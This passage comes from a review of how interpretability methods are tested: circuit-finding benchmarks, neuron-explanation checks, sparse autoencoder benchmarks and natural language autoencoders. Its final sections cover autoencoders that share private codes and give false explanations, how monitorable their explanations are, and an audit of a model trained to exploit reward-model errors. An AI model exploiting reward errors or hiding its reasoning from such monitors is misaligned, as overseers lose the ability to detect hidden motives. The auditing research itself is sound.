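| Refined version, averaging gradients over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Refined version, averaging gradients over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Across all tasks, the refined version that averages over inputs did best overall, followed closely by the one that averages over activations. The rankings differed between the known circuit and the real models. Exact patching scored best on GPT-2 but below random on the known circuit. Using averages as replacements beat using a contrasting input on the known circuit but was far worse on GPT-2.

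This may be because the small trained network is a poor stand-in for GPT-2, or because the real-model score is at fault, since CMD itself uses contrasting inputs and so favours methods that do the same. One network with a known circuit is not enough to tell which explanation is right. In the later competition that Arad and colleagues describe, averaging the scores of four methods gave the highest CPR in several comparisons. A submission that discarded connections whose effect changed sign between samples did especially well on CMD.

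The second track tests methods for finding where a model stores a particular concept, such as the carried 1 in an addition. The tester swaps the supposed "carry" between two sums. For example, 17 + 25 carries a 1 and 30 + 47 does not, so moving the carry value from the second sum into the first should make the model answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the share of swaps that have the predicted effect.

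Distributed alignment search, which learns directions in the activations by training them until the swaps work, did best overall. SAE features were generally no better than single neurons. For the answer to the science questions in Gemma-2, the averages across layers were 88% for alignment search, 82% for neurons and 70% for SAE features. Alignment search has an advantage because the experimenters specify which concept it should find. It could also find a direction that steers the answer when someone intervenes on it, even if the model makes little use of that direction otherwise.

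No method convincingly found the carried 1. *MIB* suggests that the models may have no variable for it, or may store it in a form that these methods cannot detect. On a program compiled with Tracr, the tester would know which of these explanations was correct.

### Predicting new cases from the explanation alone

An explanation of a neuron should let someone who has not seen its activations predict them. The tester gives the explanation to a person or a language model, collects predictions for new inputs, and compares them with the real activations. This test doesn't require knowing the correct explanation, because the neuron's activations can be measured directly.

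A test's result depends heavily on the choice of inputs. In an early project, GPT-4 described neurons in GPT-2 XL, and the researchers checked each description on ten texts, five that activated the neuron most and five chosen at random. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) shows how a false description could get a perfect score. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" and the description is "the years 2000 and 2001". If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the five random texts have about a 0.5% chance of revealing the mistake.

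They then tested 300 of the best-scoring descriptions on sentences written to expose both false predictions of activation and missed activations. When a description implied that a neuron would activate, the neuron did so 64% of the time, and the descriptions covered only half of the cases in which the neurons were active. Swapping the neurons' activations between prompts such as "The year after 2023 is" gave no evidence that the neurons passed the described concept on to the output. A description may predict a neuron's activations perfectly even if the neuron has no effect on the rest of the network.

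In 2024, Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues introduced MAIA, an agent that describes neurons in image models by running experiments. It is an early example of a single method tested both with and without known answers. *AnyBottle* (2026), which uses a version of MAIA, reports that the agent can look at the images that activate a neuron most, generate new images, edit existing ones and read the neuron's response.

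MAIA's developers first tested it on synthetic neurons, which respond to a known object or combination of objects, and compared its descriptions with the correct ones. Real neurons have no known correct description, so the developers checked whether images generated to fit MAIA's description activated the neuron more than unrelated images did. On both kinds of neuron, MAIA's descriptions were comparable to those of human experts.

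*CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar prediction test and checks it on the output neurons of image classifiers, whose correct descriptions are known because each neuron stands for a labelled class. For one classifier, images generated from the right label activated the neuron more than control images did in 98% of comparisons, while images generated from random labels did so in 47%, about chance. The test can therefore distinguish a correct description from a random one. But it tests only images that fit the description, so it would not detect a description that is too narrow. For example, if a neuron responds to all dogs, pictures of poodles will activate it, and the description "poodles" will pass the test.

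*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) estimates the correlation between a neuron's activations and the presence of the described concept over a whole image collection. A description scores lower if it is too narrow or too broad. On 200 neurons from two image models, MAIA had an average correlation of 0.12, while the best of the five methods, Linear Explanations, reached 0.19 with labels chosen from a fixed list.

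The researchers suggest that MAIA's descriptions are too specific because it concentrates on the strongest activations. This may also explain why tests on synthetic neurons did not reveal the problem. A synthetic neuron activates only when its object appears, so the images that activate it most show nearly everything it does, whereas a real neuron also responds weakly to many other images.

### Agreement between methods

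A tester may treat agreement between several methods as evidence that their explanation is right. The usual measures of agreement are the overlap between the methods' top features and the correlation between their feature rankings. Agreement is weaker evidence when the methods are likely to make the same mistakes.

SHAP and integrated gradients give identical results for the two income-only loan models that illustrate Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, but neither can show whether earning slightly more would help an applicant.

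A shared component can also produce agreement less obviously. Oikarinen and colleagues scored description methods once with SigLIP, a model that estimates whether a text matches an image, and once with paid human raters. The two rankings were similar, which they take as evidence that the automatic scores are reliable. However, one of their two ways of combining the human ratings used SigLIP's estimates as the starting assumption. Without those estimates, a method called Describe-and-Dissect moved from fourth place in the automatic ranking to second on one of the image models, although the gaps were small compared with the noise. The winning method was trained on SigLIP's labels, but it also came first when the human ratings were combined without SigLIP, so the main result does not depend on including SigLIP in that step.

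Disagreement between methods is easier to interpret, but only if they are meant to measure the same thing. In the diabetes case that Rawal and colleagues describe, SHAP and integrated gradients may be comparing the patient with different reference groups, so both explanations may be correct.

### Usefulness for a task with a checkable outcome

A tester can also check whether an explanation helps people do a task whose result is easy to verify, such as catching a model's mistakes or removing a bias without losing accuracy. Banks care about such results, and the test doesn't require a definition of faithfulness. However, an explanation can pass without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random punctuation whenever the model is wrong, which would help users catch mistakes without showing why the model made them.

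Munigety's last stage tests whether the features are useful. Each of the ten name features served as a monitor that flags when the model is about to answer with a particular name. The test set for each feature had 50 prompts in which the name was the answer and 200 that did not contain the name. All ten features separated the two groups perfectly, but so would a text search for the name. A harder test would use prompts in which the name appears but is not the answer, and would compare the features with a black-box baseline that reads only the prompt.

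The features still separated the groups perfectly after Munigety reworded the prompts as "After Mary and John arrived at the shop, it was John who handed a drink to". But the average effect of removing a feature fell from 0.89 to 0.42, and for "Sid" it fell from 0.85 to 0.08. A company could still use the "Sid" feature to detect the name in reworded sentences, but switching it off would do almost nothing to stop the model from answering "Sid".

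## Sparse autoencoders: checking scores against known features

SAEs added little in Pando, but that result cannot show whether they found the wrong directions or found useful ones that were poorly described. Nobody has a list of the right directions for a real model, so researchers judge SAEs by substitute measures, which are scores that need no ground truth and are meant to track the quality of an explanation. The standard collection for SAEs is SAEBench. A bank choosing between two SAEs for its loan model would probably run SAEBench on both and keep the one with the higher scores. This makes sense only if SAEs with higher scores tend to find better directions. Researchers can check that on artificial activations whose directions they chose themselves.

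### Activations built from known directions

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, replace the language model with a formula. Each artificial activation **a** is a list of 768 numbers:

**a** = c₁**d**₁ + c₂**d**₂ + … + c_N**d**_N + **b**, with N = 16,384.

Each **d** is a fixed direction of length 1 that represents one feature, each c is the strength of that feature (0 if it is absent), and **b** is a constant. In a loan model, **d**₁ might represent "self-employed" and **d**₂ "has a mortgage", although the benchmark's features don't correspond to concepts like these. Only 768 directions can be at right angles to one another in 768 dimensions, so the features overlap. The cosine similarity between a feature and its closest neighbour averages about 0.15, where 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction.

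The generator chooses the strengths in four steps:

1. It draws a random number for each feature, with some correlation between features, and activates those whose number exceeds a threshold. The most common feature is active in about 40% of samples and the rarest in about 0.05%.
2. It draws a strength for each active feature.
3. It applies a hierarchy to 10,880 of the features. A "child" such as "self-employed plumber" can be active only if its "parent", "self-employed", is active too, and only one child of the same parent can be active at a time.
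4. It makes each child stronger or weaker in line with its parent.

On average, 34 features are active at once. The SAE receives only the finished activations. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend giving it 4,096 latents (its learned units), because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer latents than the model has features. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), by other researchers, includes runs with 16,384, one for every feature.

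### A matching score for two features

To measure recovery, the tester pairs each latent's direction **w** with a different true direction **d**, choosing the pairs that give the highest total similarity. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is the average over the M pairs:

MCC = (1/M) Σ |**w** · **d**|.

Suppose there are two features, **d**₁ = (1, 0) and **d**₂ = (0, 1), and the SAE has learned **w**₁ = (1, 0) and **w**₂ = (0.8, 0.6). Pairing **w**₁ with **d**₁ and **w**₂ with **d**₂ gives (1 + 0.6)/2 = 0.8. The opposite pairing gives (0 + 0.8)/2 = 0.4, so the MCC is 0.8. If both latents could be matched to **d**₁, the average would be 0.9, even though neither latent represents **d**₂ well.

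The MCC compares directions but does not measure when each latent is active. If the two latents swapped directions, the latent that responds to self-employed applicants would have the wrong direction, but the MCC would still be 0.8. The benchmark therefore also calculates each latent's F1 score as a detector for its best-matching feature.

The best SAEs reached an F1 of about 0.88, while linear classifiers trained with the correct labels on the 4,096 most common features averaged 0.974. The activations therefore contain enough information to detect these features almost perfectly, but the SAEs, which learn without labels, don't recover all of it.

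### Five patterns from language models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report that five patterns known from SAEs on language models also appear on their artificial activations:

- Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested groups of latents to reconstruct the activation on their own, have the best latents but reconstruct activations poorly.
- Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each contribution before choosing the next, reconstruct activations very well but have poor latents.
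- SAE latents detect concepts less well than classifiers trained with labels.
- Allowing more latents to be active at once raises recall and lowers precision.
- Two popular designs, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, perform about equally well.

The researchers conclude that performance on the benchmark transfers to SAEs trained on language models, but these patterns don't fully support that conclusion. The results agree only on which design comes first and whether a score rises or falls, so a bank could not use them to predict how many of its model's features an SAE would find. The patterns were also known in advance, and the researchers tuned some settings, including JumpReLU's, to work well on artificial data. The evidence would be stronger if they had predicted a new pattern from the benchmark and then confirmed it on a language model.

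Some of the patterns depend on the settings. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained four designs on the same benchmark, with 20 and with 100 active latents. Matryoshka SAEs had the lowest recovery at both settings (0.31 and 0.38). JumpReLU was clearly ahead of BatchTopK at 20 (0.44 against 0.32) and level with it at 100. The paper's score uses the closest match without requiring one-to-one pairs, so it is not an MCC, but that difference alone probably doesn't explain the change in ranking.

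The benchmark also assumes that every feature is a single direction. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes evidence that language models represent days, months and years as positions on a circle, which requires two dimensions, although this interpretation is contested. If it is right, the benchmark leaves out a difficulty that SAEs face on language models. The review also notes that Matryoshka SAEs did not stand out from other designs in experiments on board games, where the ground truth is known.

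Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also make a more cautious claim that is easier to defend. They call the benchmark a lower-bound test, because an autoencoder design that fails when all features are single directions is unlikely to work on a language model. This argument is weaker if the benchmark is not really easier than a language model, and in one way its artificial activations may be harder. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso calculate that the benchmark's features overlap about as much as a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B, and more than trillions would in a modern large model.

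When the researchers reduced the number of dimensions, the features overlapped more. Matching pursuit SAEs then reconstructed the activations better but recovered the features less well, because they had learned to use accidental overlaps. On a language model, where the true features are unknown, a tester would have seen only the improved reconstruction and might have counted it as progress.

### The measures in SAEBench

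Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, used the artificial activations to test SAEBench itself. The audit covers these measures:

- **Sparse probing** selects the k latents that best separate two classes of text, such as French and other languages, and trains a classifier on those latents alone. High accuracy from few latents suggests that the SAE has isolated the concept. A newer version, sae-probes, uses 113 datasets instead of five.
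- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** trains a classifier for each of several related classes, such as professions. It switches off the N latents that matter most to one classifier and measures how much more that classifier suffers than the others.
- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** trains a classifier on skewed data, for instance data in which all the doctors are men. It then switches off the N latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.
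- **Automatic interpretation** uses one language model to describe latents and another to predict, from the descriptions, which texts activate them.
- **RAVEL** edits latents to change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, and checks that related facts, such as the language people speak there, stay the same.

Chanin first ran each measure five times on one public SAE for Gemma-2-2B, changing only the random seed. Two SAEs scored once each must differ by about 3.93 times the standard deviation of those five scores for the difference to be reliable at the 95% level. This threshold was 0.008 for sae-probes with five latents and 0.083 for TPP with N = 50. The TPP threshold was almost as large as the average score of 0.094, so a single comparison at that setting would mostly measure noise.

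However, repeatability is not enough, because counting an SAE's latents would give the same answer every time without measuring their quality.

### Thirty-five SAEs and a perfect one

Chanin tested whether the scores track quality by training 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench (five designs, each at seven levels of sparsity) and building artificial versions of the tasks. A probing task might be to detect whether feature 1,347 is active, or whether features 17 and 1,098 are active together. Tasks that combine features imitate human concepts that correspond to several of a model's features.

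The SAEs had 4,096 latents, so Chanin assumed that they learn roughly the 4,096 most common features. Tasks about rarer features served as negative controls, because a measure of how well an SAE represents its features should not reward it for features it does not represent.

The table gives the rank correlation between each score and the MCC among the 35 trained SAEs. A negative value means that better SAEs tend to score lower.

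| Measure and task | Smallest setting | Middle setting | Largest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (k = 1, 4, 16), one common feature | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Sparse probing, combination of common features | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing, common and rare features mixed | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| Sparse probing, one rare feature (control) | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Sparse probing, combination of rare features (control) | −0.29 | −0.41 | −0.22 |
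| TPP (N = 10, 100, 500), common features | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPP, rare features (control) | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| SCR (N = 10, 100, 500), common features | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing did best. Its correlations were positive on every task that included common features and mostly weak or negative on the controls. It was less useful for distinguishing good SAEs from very good ones. With 16 latents and one common feature, almost every trained SAE scored above 0.99, although their MCCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

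TPP did not correlate with recovery at its standard setting of N = 10. At larger settings it had some correlation, but the correlation was higher on the controls. The 0.71 on rare features suggests that TPP responds to something other than recovery, perhaps to latents that mix several features. Without the controls, a researcher might have accepted the measure because of its 0.60 correlation at N = 500.

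At its standard setting of N = 10, SCR has a seemingly acceptable correlation of 0.65, but it ranks Chanin's oracle below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. The oracle is an SAE with the true directions and exact strengths of the 4,096 most common features. The fixed N may partly explain its low rank. In these tasks, the attribute to be removed consists of one or two features, which the oracle represents with one or two latents, so switching off ten latents also removes at least eight that represent something else. Switching off 500 removes far more. If this lowers the oracle's score, SCR penalises SAEs for keeping features separate, which would help explain the correlation of −0.64 at N = 500.

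### How far the calibration carries

Chanin repeated the tests on three variants of the artificial model, in which features were active less often, more often, or with more variable strength. For trained SAEs, the correlation between SCR at N = 10 and the MCC ranged from −0.10 to 0.90. These figures are rough because each variant had only five trained SAEs, and swapping two neighbours in a perfect ranking of five lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.9. Even so, the range gives a bank little reason to rely on SCR for its own model, since the bank does not know which variant that model resembles.

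The results for the negative controls also changed. When Chanin included the oracle and some deliberately damaged SAEs in the ranking, the correlation for sparse probing on single rare features was 0.23 on the original model, 0.73 when features were active more often, and 0.67 when their strengths varied more. Chanin's explanation is that a classifier can detect a rare feature indirectly, through latents for related features, once it is active often enough. The reliability of a negative control therefore depends on whether there is in fact nothing to detect.

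### Damaged SAEs and the measures without an answer key

Chanin could not check automatic interpretation or RAVEL against known features. A known feature such as feature 1,347 is only a random direction, so no description of it in words can be right or wrong. RAVEL needs a language model whose answers change when someone edits its activations. The comparison therefore omits automatic interpretation, the measure closest to what a bank wants from an SAE, which is a readable account of each latent.

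Chanin could still test these measures on SAEs that ought to score badly. An SAE has an encoder, which determines which latents are active, and a decoder, which holds their directions. Chanin took a public SAE for Gemma-2-2B and made one copy with a shuffled decoder and another with random weights but the same average number of active latents.

| Measure | Intact SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
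|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Automatic interpretation | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| TPP, N = 10 | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

Sparse probing and automatic interpretation missed the shuffled decoder completely, because both use only the encoder. Sparse probing still tracked the MCC among trained SAEs, presumably because encoders and decoders improve together. A bank that wants to monitor when its model considers self-employment could accept the risk of missing a decoder fault, but to switch the concept off, it would need a measure that tests the decoder, such as RAVEL. TPP and SCR also detected the damage, so a measure can detect gross faults and still be useless for ranking working SAEs.

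Known concepts in a real model offer another partial check. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes an experiment on GPT-2 small's indirect-object task. Earlier circuit analysis had identified the relevant attributes, such as which name occurs twice. Researchers built one direction for each value of these attributes and used the directions as a reference for SAEs. SAEs trained on text from the task came close to the reference on three causal tests, while SAEs trained on general text did worse on all three. Part of this gap may come from tuning, since the SAEs for general text took more compute to train and were tuned less.

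### Scores during training

Chanin also trained four SAEs of very different kinds on Gemma-2-2B and scored them repeatedly during training. With N = 50 or more, TPP fell for all four as training progressed. SCR fell for two of them even at its standard setting. Taken at face value, these scores would mean that training makes an SAE worse.

Chanin reasonably treats the decline as a fault in the measures, but this assumes that the SAE's recovery of the known features doesn't get worse during training. SAEs are trained to reconstruct activations, and the matching pursuit results show that reconstruction can improve while recovery gets worse. A tester could check the assumption on artificial activations by tracking the MCC alongside each score during training.

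A harder test used four Matryoshka SAEs that differed in a single setting, each trained from three random seeds. Researchers who develop SAEs usually compare variants about this similar. Only seven of 34 scores separated the four variants with confidence: four that measure reconstruction, two versions of sae-probes, and the main RAVEL score. For nine of the remaining scores, a different variant scored best with each seed.

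### How much of an SAE can stay random

The copy with random weights still scored 0.744 on sparse probing, where guessing would give about 0.5. Korznikov and colleagues tested how well an SAE can score when part of it is left untrained. They first trained SAEs on their own artificial activations, with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and about 20 active at a time. When all features were equally common, BatchTopK SAEs reproduced about 67% of the variation in the activations but matched only three of the 3,200 features with a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK, a simpler design, matched 99.9% of the features. When some features were much more common than others, TopK recovered 43% of them and the other three designs recovered 7–9%, almost all of them the most common features.

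For real activations they trained ordinary SAEs and three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder.** The directions are random and stay fixed, while the encoder learns.
- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder's weights are random and stay fixed, while the decoder and the activation thresholds learn.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** Each direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting point must stay at 0.8 or above.

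The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Causal editing is the RAVEL score, and explained variance is the share of variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces.

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
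| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

On automatic interpretation, the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs, but they use whichever baseline did best on each score. The frozen decoder came close on sparse probing but was far behind on causal editing. The soft-frozen decoder came close on causal editing but was behind on sparse probing, by a smaller margin. In their significance tests, which also cover another layer and Llama-3-8B, the trained SAEs did significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for sparse probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. With three seeds per SAE, the remaining comparisons do not show that the baselines and trained SAEs perform equally well.

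A latent in the soft-frozen decoder can also learn a good deal about a true feature while staying within the limit, which sets a minimum cosine similarity with its random start. If **r** is the random start and **f** is a true feature at right angles to it, the direction 0.8**r** + 0.6**f** is allowed, and its cosine similarity with **f** is 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the decoder's directions have practically no chance of reaching a given true feature exactly, but that doesn't rule out partial matches like this one. Raising the limit from 0.8 to 0.95 reduces the possible similarity with **f** from 0.6 to about 0.31. Sparse probing scores then fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and causal editing scores from 0.73 to 0.68, so partial matches explain only part of the baseline's success.

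TopK illustrates a problem with moving between stages. It recovered artificial features far better than the other designs, but on Gemma its frozen versions again came close to the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues infer that its earlier success was an artefact of the artificial data. They may be right, but they rely on scores that they consider too weak to certify an SAE. A TopK SAE that had recovered Gemma's features correctly might have produced the same results.

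### Random models and evidence on the other side

In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on transformers with random weights. The latents received about the same automatic interpretability scores as those from trained transformers. A random transformer still receives real words, so some of its activations may track particular words without any learned computation. A readable description of a latent in the bank's model could likewise reflect the text of the applications rather than anything the model learned about lending.

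*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports that directions read from a model's output weights, with no further training, matched trained SAEs on sparse probing at most of the places tested in Gemma 3 4B. This is weaker evidence that directions can score well by chance, because the weights come from a trained model and may contain real structure.

Chanin's damaged SAEs partly answer the doubts raised by the random baselines. A copy with entirely random weights scored well below the intact SAE on every measure, whereas each of Korznikov and colleagues' baselines had at least one trained part. The two studies used different SAEs and settings, but together they suggest that the trained part can make up for much of what the random part lacks. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) used data with known features to test a search for the true directions. When the search started from a trained TopK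 SAE, it began with an MCC of 0.87 and reached 0.94 within five rounds. When it started from random directions, it began at 0.30 and needed about 50 rounds to reach the same level. The trained SAE had clearly learned something about the features, even if the usual scores often fail to show it.

Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. They recommend training all three baselines alongside any new design, on the same data and with several seeds, and reporting the gap for each score separately. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* applies the same idea to stability by comparing the similarity between SAEs trained from different seeds with the similarity expected from random directions. In experiments with limited computing power, reconstruction appeared to have stopped improving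 while the similarity was still within 1.5% of the random level. A bank that checked only reconstruction would have considered such an SAE finished, although a second training run would have produced largely different directions.

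## Natural language autoencoders: tests with and without known answers

An SAE latent comes without a description, and even a good latent is of little use to an auditor if its description is poor. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, generate descriptions directly. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained NLAs to reconstruct activations. As with SAEs, this raises the question of whether a better reconstruction means a better explanation. The question is easier to investigate with NLAs because their explanations are in words and testers can check many of the claims.

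### From activation to text and back

An NLA consists of two modified copies of the language model under study. The verbaliser receives the activation h from one layer at one token and writes a text of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor sees only this text and returns an activation ĥ. Training reduces the average squared distance between the two:

L = E[‖h − ĥ‖²].

Without initial training, the copies produce nonsense, so training starts from another model's guesses. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and writes what a language model might be representing at the end of each. The verbaliser learns to produce these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the guesses. Reinforcement learning then makes the verbaliser more likely to write texts that give a small reconstruction error, while the reconstructor keeps learning from the new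 texts.

The researchers report the share of variance explained, 1 − L/V, where V is the average squared distance between an activation and the mean activation. The guesses alone explained about 0.3–0.4 of the variance, and the finished NLAs explained 0.6–0.8.

### False explanations that rebuild the activation

The loss L does not reward true explanations. Suppose an activation in the loan model records that an applicant has high debts. If the verbaliser writes "gambles" in every such case, the reconstructor can learn that "gambles" stands for high debts. The two then share a private code, and the reconstruction is perfect although the explanation is false. A false detail can also survive if it does not increase the reconstruction error. For example, the verbaliser might write "high debts, lives in Leeds" about an applicant from York, and the error stays the same if the reconstructor ignores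 the town. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction therefore tests whether a text is enough to identify an activation, not whether it describes the activation correctly.

Both problems occur in practice. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) trained small NLAs on stories and marketplace scenes made by filling slots in a template, so the true content of every activation was known. Dingeto then changed one claim at a time and recorded whether the reconstruction got worse. In all five standard training runs, the reconstruction depended on some false claims. To test for a private code, Dingeto swapped in a second reconstructor that had never seen the verbaliser's texts. For the suspicious slots, the share of claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims still affected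 it.

Dingeto found the second problem in a published NLA for the open model Qwen2.5-7B. The NLA's explanations scored 0.84 on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), but the reconstruction detectably depended on only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims. The true share is probably higher, because a control for the method's sensitivity recovered a topic known to be in the activations only 28% of the time.

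Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, compared explanations from one published NLA with two kinds of alternative. The reconstructor ranked the original explanation above one written for a different conversation in all 320 comparisons. It ranked the original above a copy with one claim replaced by something absent from the conversation only 60.2% of the time (standard error 6.7 percentage points), which is not clearly better than chance. However, the study treats the verbaliser's own text as true, so some edits may have replaced one false claim with another.

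### Checks against information known from elsewhere

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used five tests in which they could anticipate what an activation should contain. A grader read the NLA's explanations and tried to answer questions about the text or the model's behaviour. Scores rose during training for all three Claude models, though sometimes only a little, as when the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86% on the classification test. The researchers point out that a language model with the full input would probably do well on all five, so the tests can compare NLAs but cannot show that an auditor needs one. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) had already found that, on some tasks, descriptions of activations add nothing to what the input reveals.

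Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, looked for information that a model has but cannot report. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book or an essayist's native language, either from the document or from an NLA's explanations of a few activations. For almost all 32 wordings of the question, Qwen3-8B was more accurate with the explanations than with the document. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, was even more accurate using only the document, so an auditor with a strong model might not need the NLA here. It is unclear how much of the inference took place in Qwen3-8B, because the NLA's verbaliser is itself a language model and can draw conclusions that the activation does not contain.

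They also tracked their scores over 500 training steps. Every score improved in the first 100. After that, the scores for book period and for naming a method that could have solved a maths problem fell, while reconstruction kept improving. A bank that picked the NLA version with the best reconstruction could therefore end up with a worse auditing tool. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) reports a related trade-off, in which standard training makes explanations more useful for predicting behaviour but also adds more unsupported details.

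### How often the explanations are false

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their NLA makes false claims. Given a passage about Korean historical records, for example, it named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. For Opus 4.6, about 64% of claims about a text's theme were right, compared with 28% of claims about named people or things and 24% of claims about other details. The overall rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training.

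A claim was more likely to be true if it also appeared in the explanations of neighbouring tokens. Deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too irregular to check single claims reliably using the reconstructor. The researchers therefore read explanations for recurring themes and look for independent support. They derived these rules from claims about the input text, which anyone can check. It is unknown whether the rules also hold for claims about a model's reasoning.

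Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims by adding a reward for accuracy during a short final phase of training. When they applied such a reward throughout training, the explanations became vague.

### Training that starts from false explanations

Independent researchers tested how much the starting guesses matter. They trained one NLA for Qwen2.5-7B on Claude's ordinary guesses and another on guesses Claude was told to make false. They call a claim "plausible" if it is true of the text, whether or not it sounds convincing.

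| Starting guesses | Variance explained before reinforcement learning | Variance explained at the end | Plausible claims before | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Implausible | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs finished with nearly the same reconstruction score, although one made about eleven times as many true claims as the other. Reinforcement learning also made the normally trained NLA less truthful, though it did remove useless text. When the researchers added a sentence demanding the destruction of Carthage to every guess, it disappeared from the explanations within 100 steps. That sentence took up space without helping the reconstruction, whereas a false claim that varies with the text can help.

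One likely reason for the high scores is that even the false guesses usually quoted the snippet's last word correctly. *Some observations about NLA explanations* describes a test on Gemma 3 12B in which removing the final paragraph of an explanation, which covers the last token, hurt reconstruction far more than removing the other two. The independent study used one small model and a fifth of the usual documents, and Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 made far more true claims despite a lower reconstruction score, so the low accuracy may not carry over to Claude. But the study does show that explanations can score high even when they are almost entirely false.

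### Rewording an explanation

To look for private codes, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased explanations, shuffled their points or translated them into French, then rebuilt the activations from the altered text. These changes would break a code that relied on particular words or their order. The reconstruction scores dropped only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Shortening the explanations or removing their contradictions lowered the scores more, but those changes also remove information. Denamganaï found a similarly small effect, with rewording moving the reconstruction only 2.1% of the distance to another activation's explanation.

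These results make a code in the wording unlikely, but the content could still contain one. If "gambles" stands for high debts, then "bets money" and the French translation will probably convey this just as well. Dingeto's swap can detect such a code, because a separate reconstructor was not trained to connect gambling with debts. In the template experiments, the codes still failed with a separate reconstructor trained on differently phrased texts.

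### Editing an explanation to steer the model

An edited explanation can also test whether the information in it affects the output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Opus 4.6 complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". At the line break, before the model had written the second line, the NLA's explanation mentioned a rabbit, the rhyme the model went on to use. The test had three steps:

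1. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the explanation.
2. They rebuilt activations from the original and edited versions and took the difference, Δ.
3. They added Δ, scaled to a chosen strength, to the model's activation at the line break.

When the intervention was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The intervention worked only about half the time, and some lines were garbled. It might also have worked by making "mouse" more likely in general, without changing any plan.

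A second experiment avoids this objection. The instructions to Opus 4.6 said that even numbers earned a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. The model almost always gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and steering with the difference produced more odd numbers than steering in a random direction, even though the edit did not ask for odd numbers. The original behaviour was fragile and did not recur through Anthropic's public interface. The result supports the claim that the activation represents the reward, but it does not test the rest of the explanation.

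### Finding a planted motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reused the Claude 3.5 Haiku model that Anthropic had trained to exploit errors in reward models. Auditing agents had to discover that the model had learned about these errors. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with an NLA but no access to the training data succeeded in 12–15% of runs. Agents without an NLA succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, received one with chocolate, and found an explanation that described the chocolate as a known reward-model bias.

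The NLA's training texts did not include the invented documents about reward models, so it was not simply retrieving them. But its two halves started as copies of the altered model, which had learned from those documents. When agents could search only the data that contained the documents, ordinary search did well and the NLA gave no benefit.

The choice of layer makes this test less like a real audit. The researchers trained the NLA just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained at a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models. An auditor would not know in advance which layer held a hidden motive, so they would have to try several and would get more false leads.

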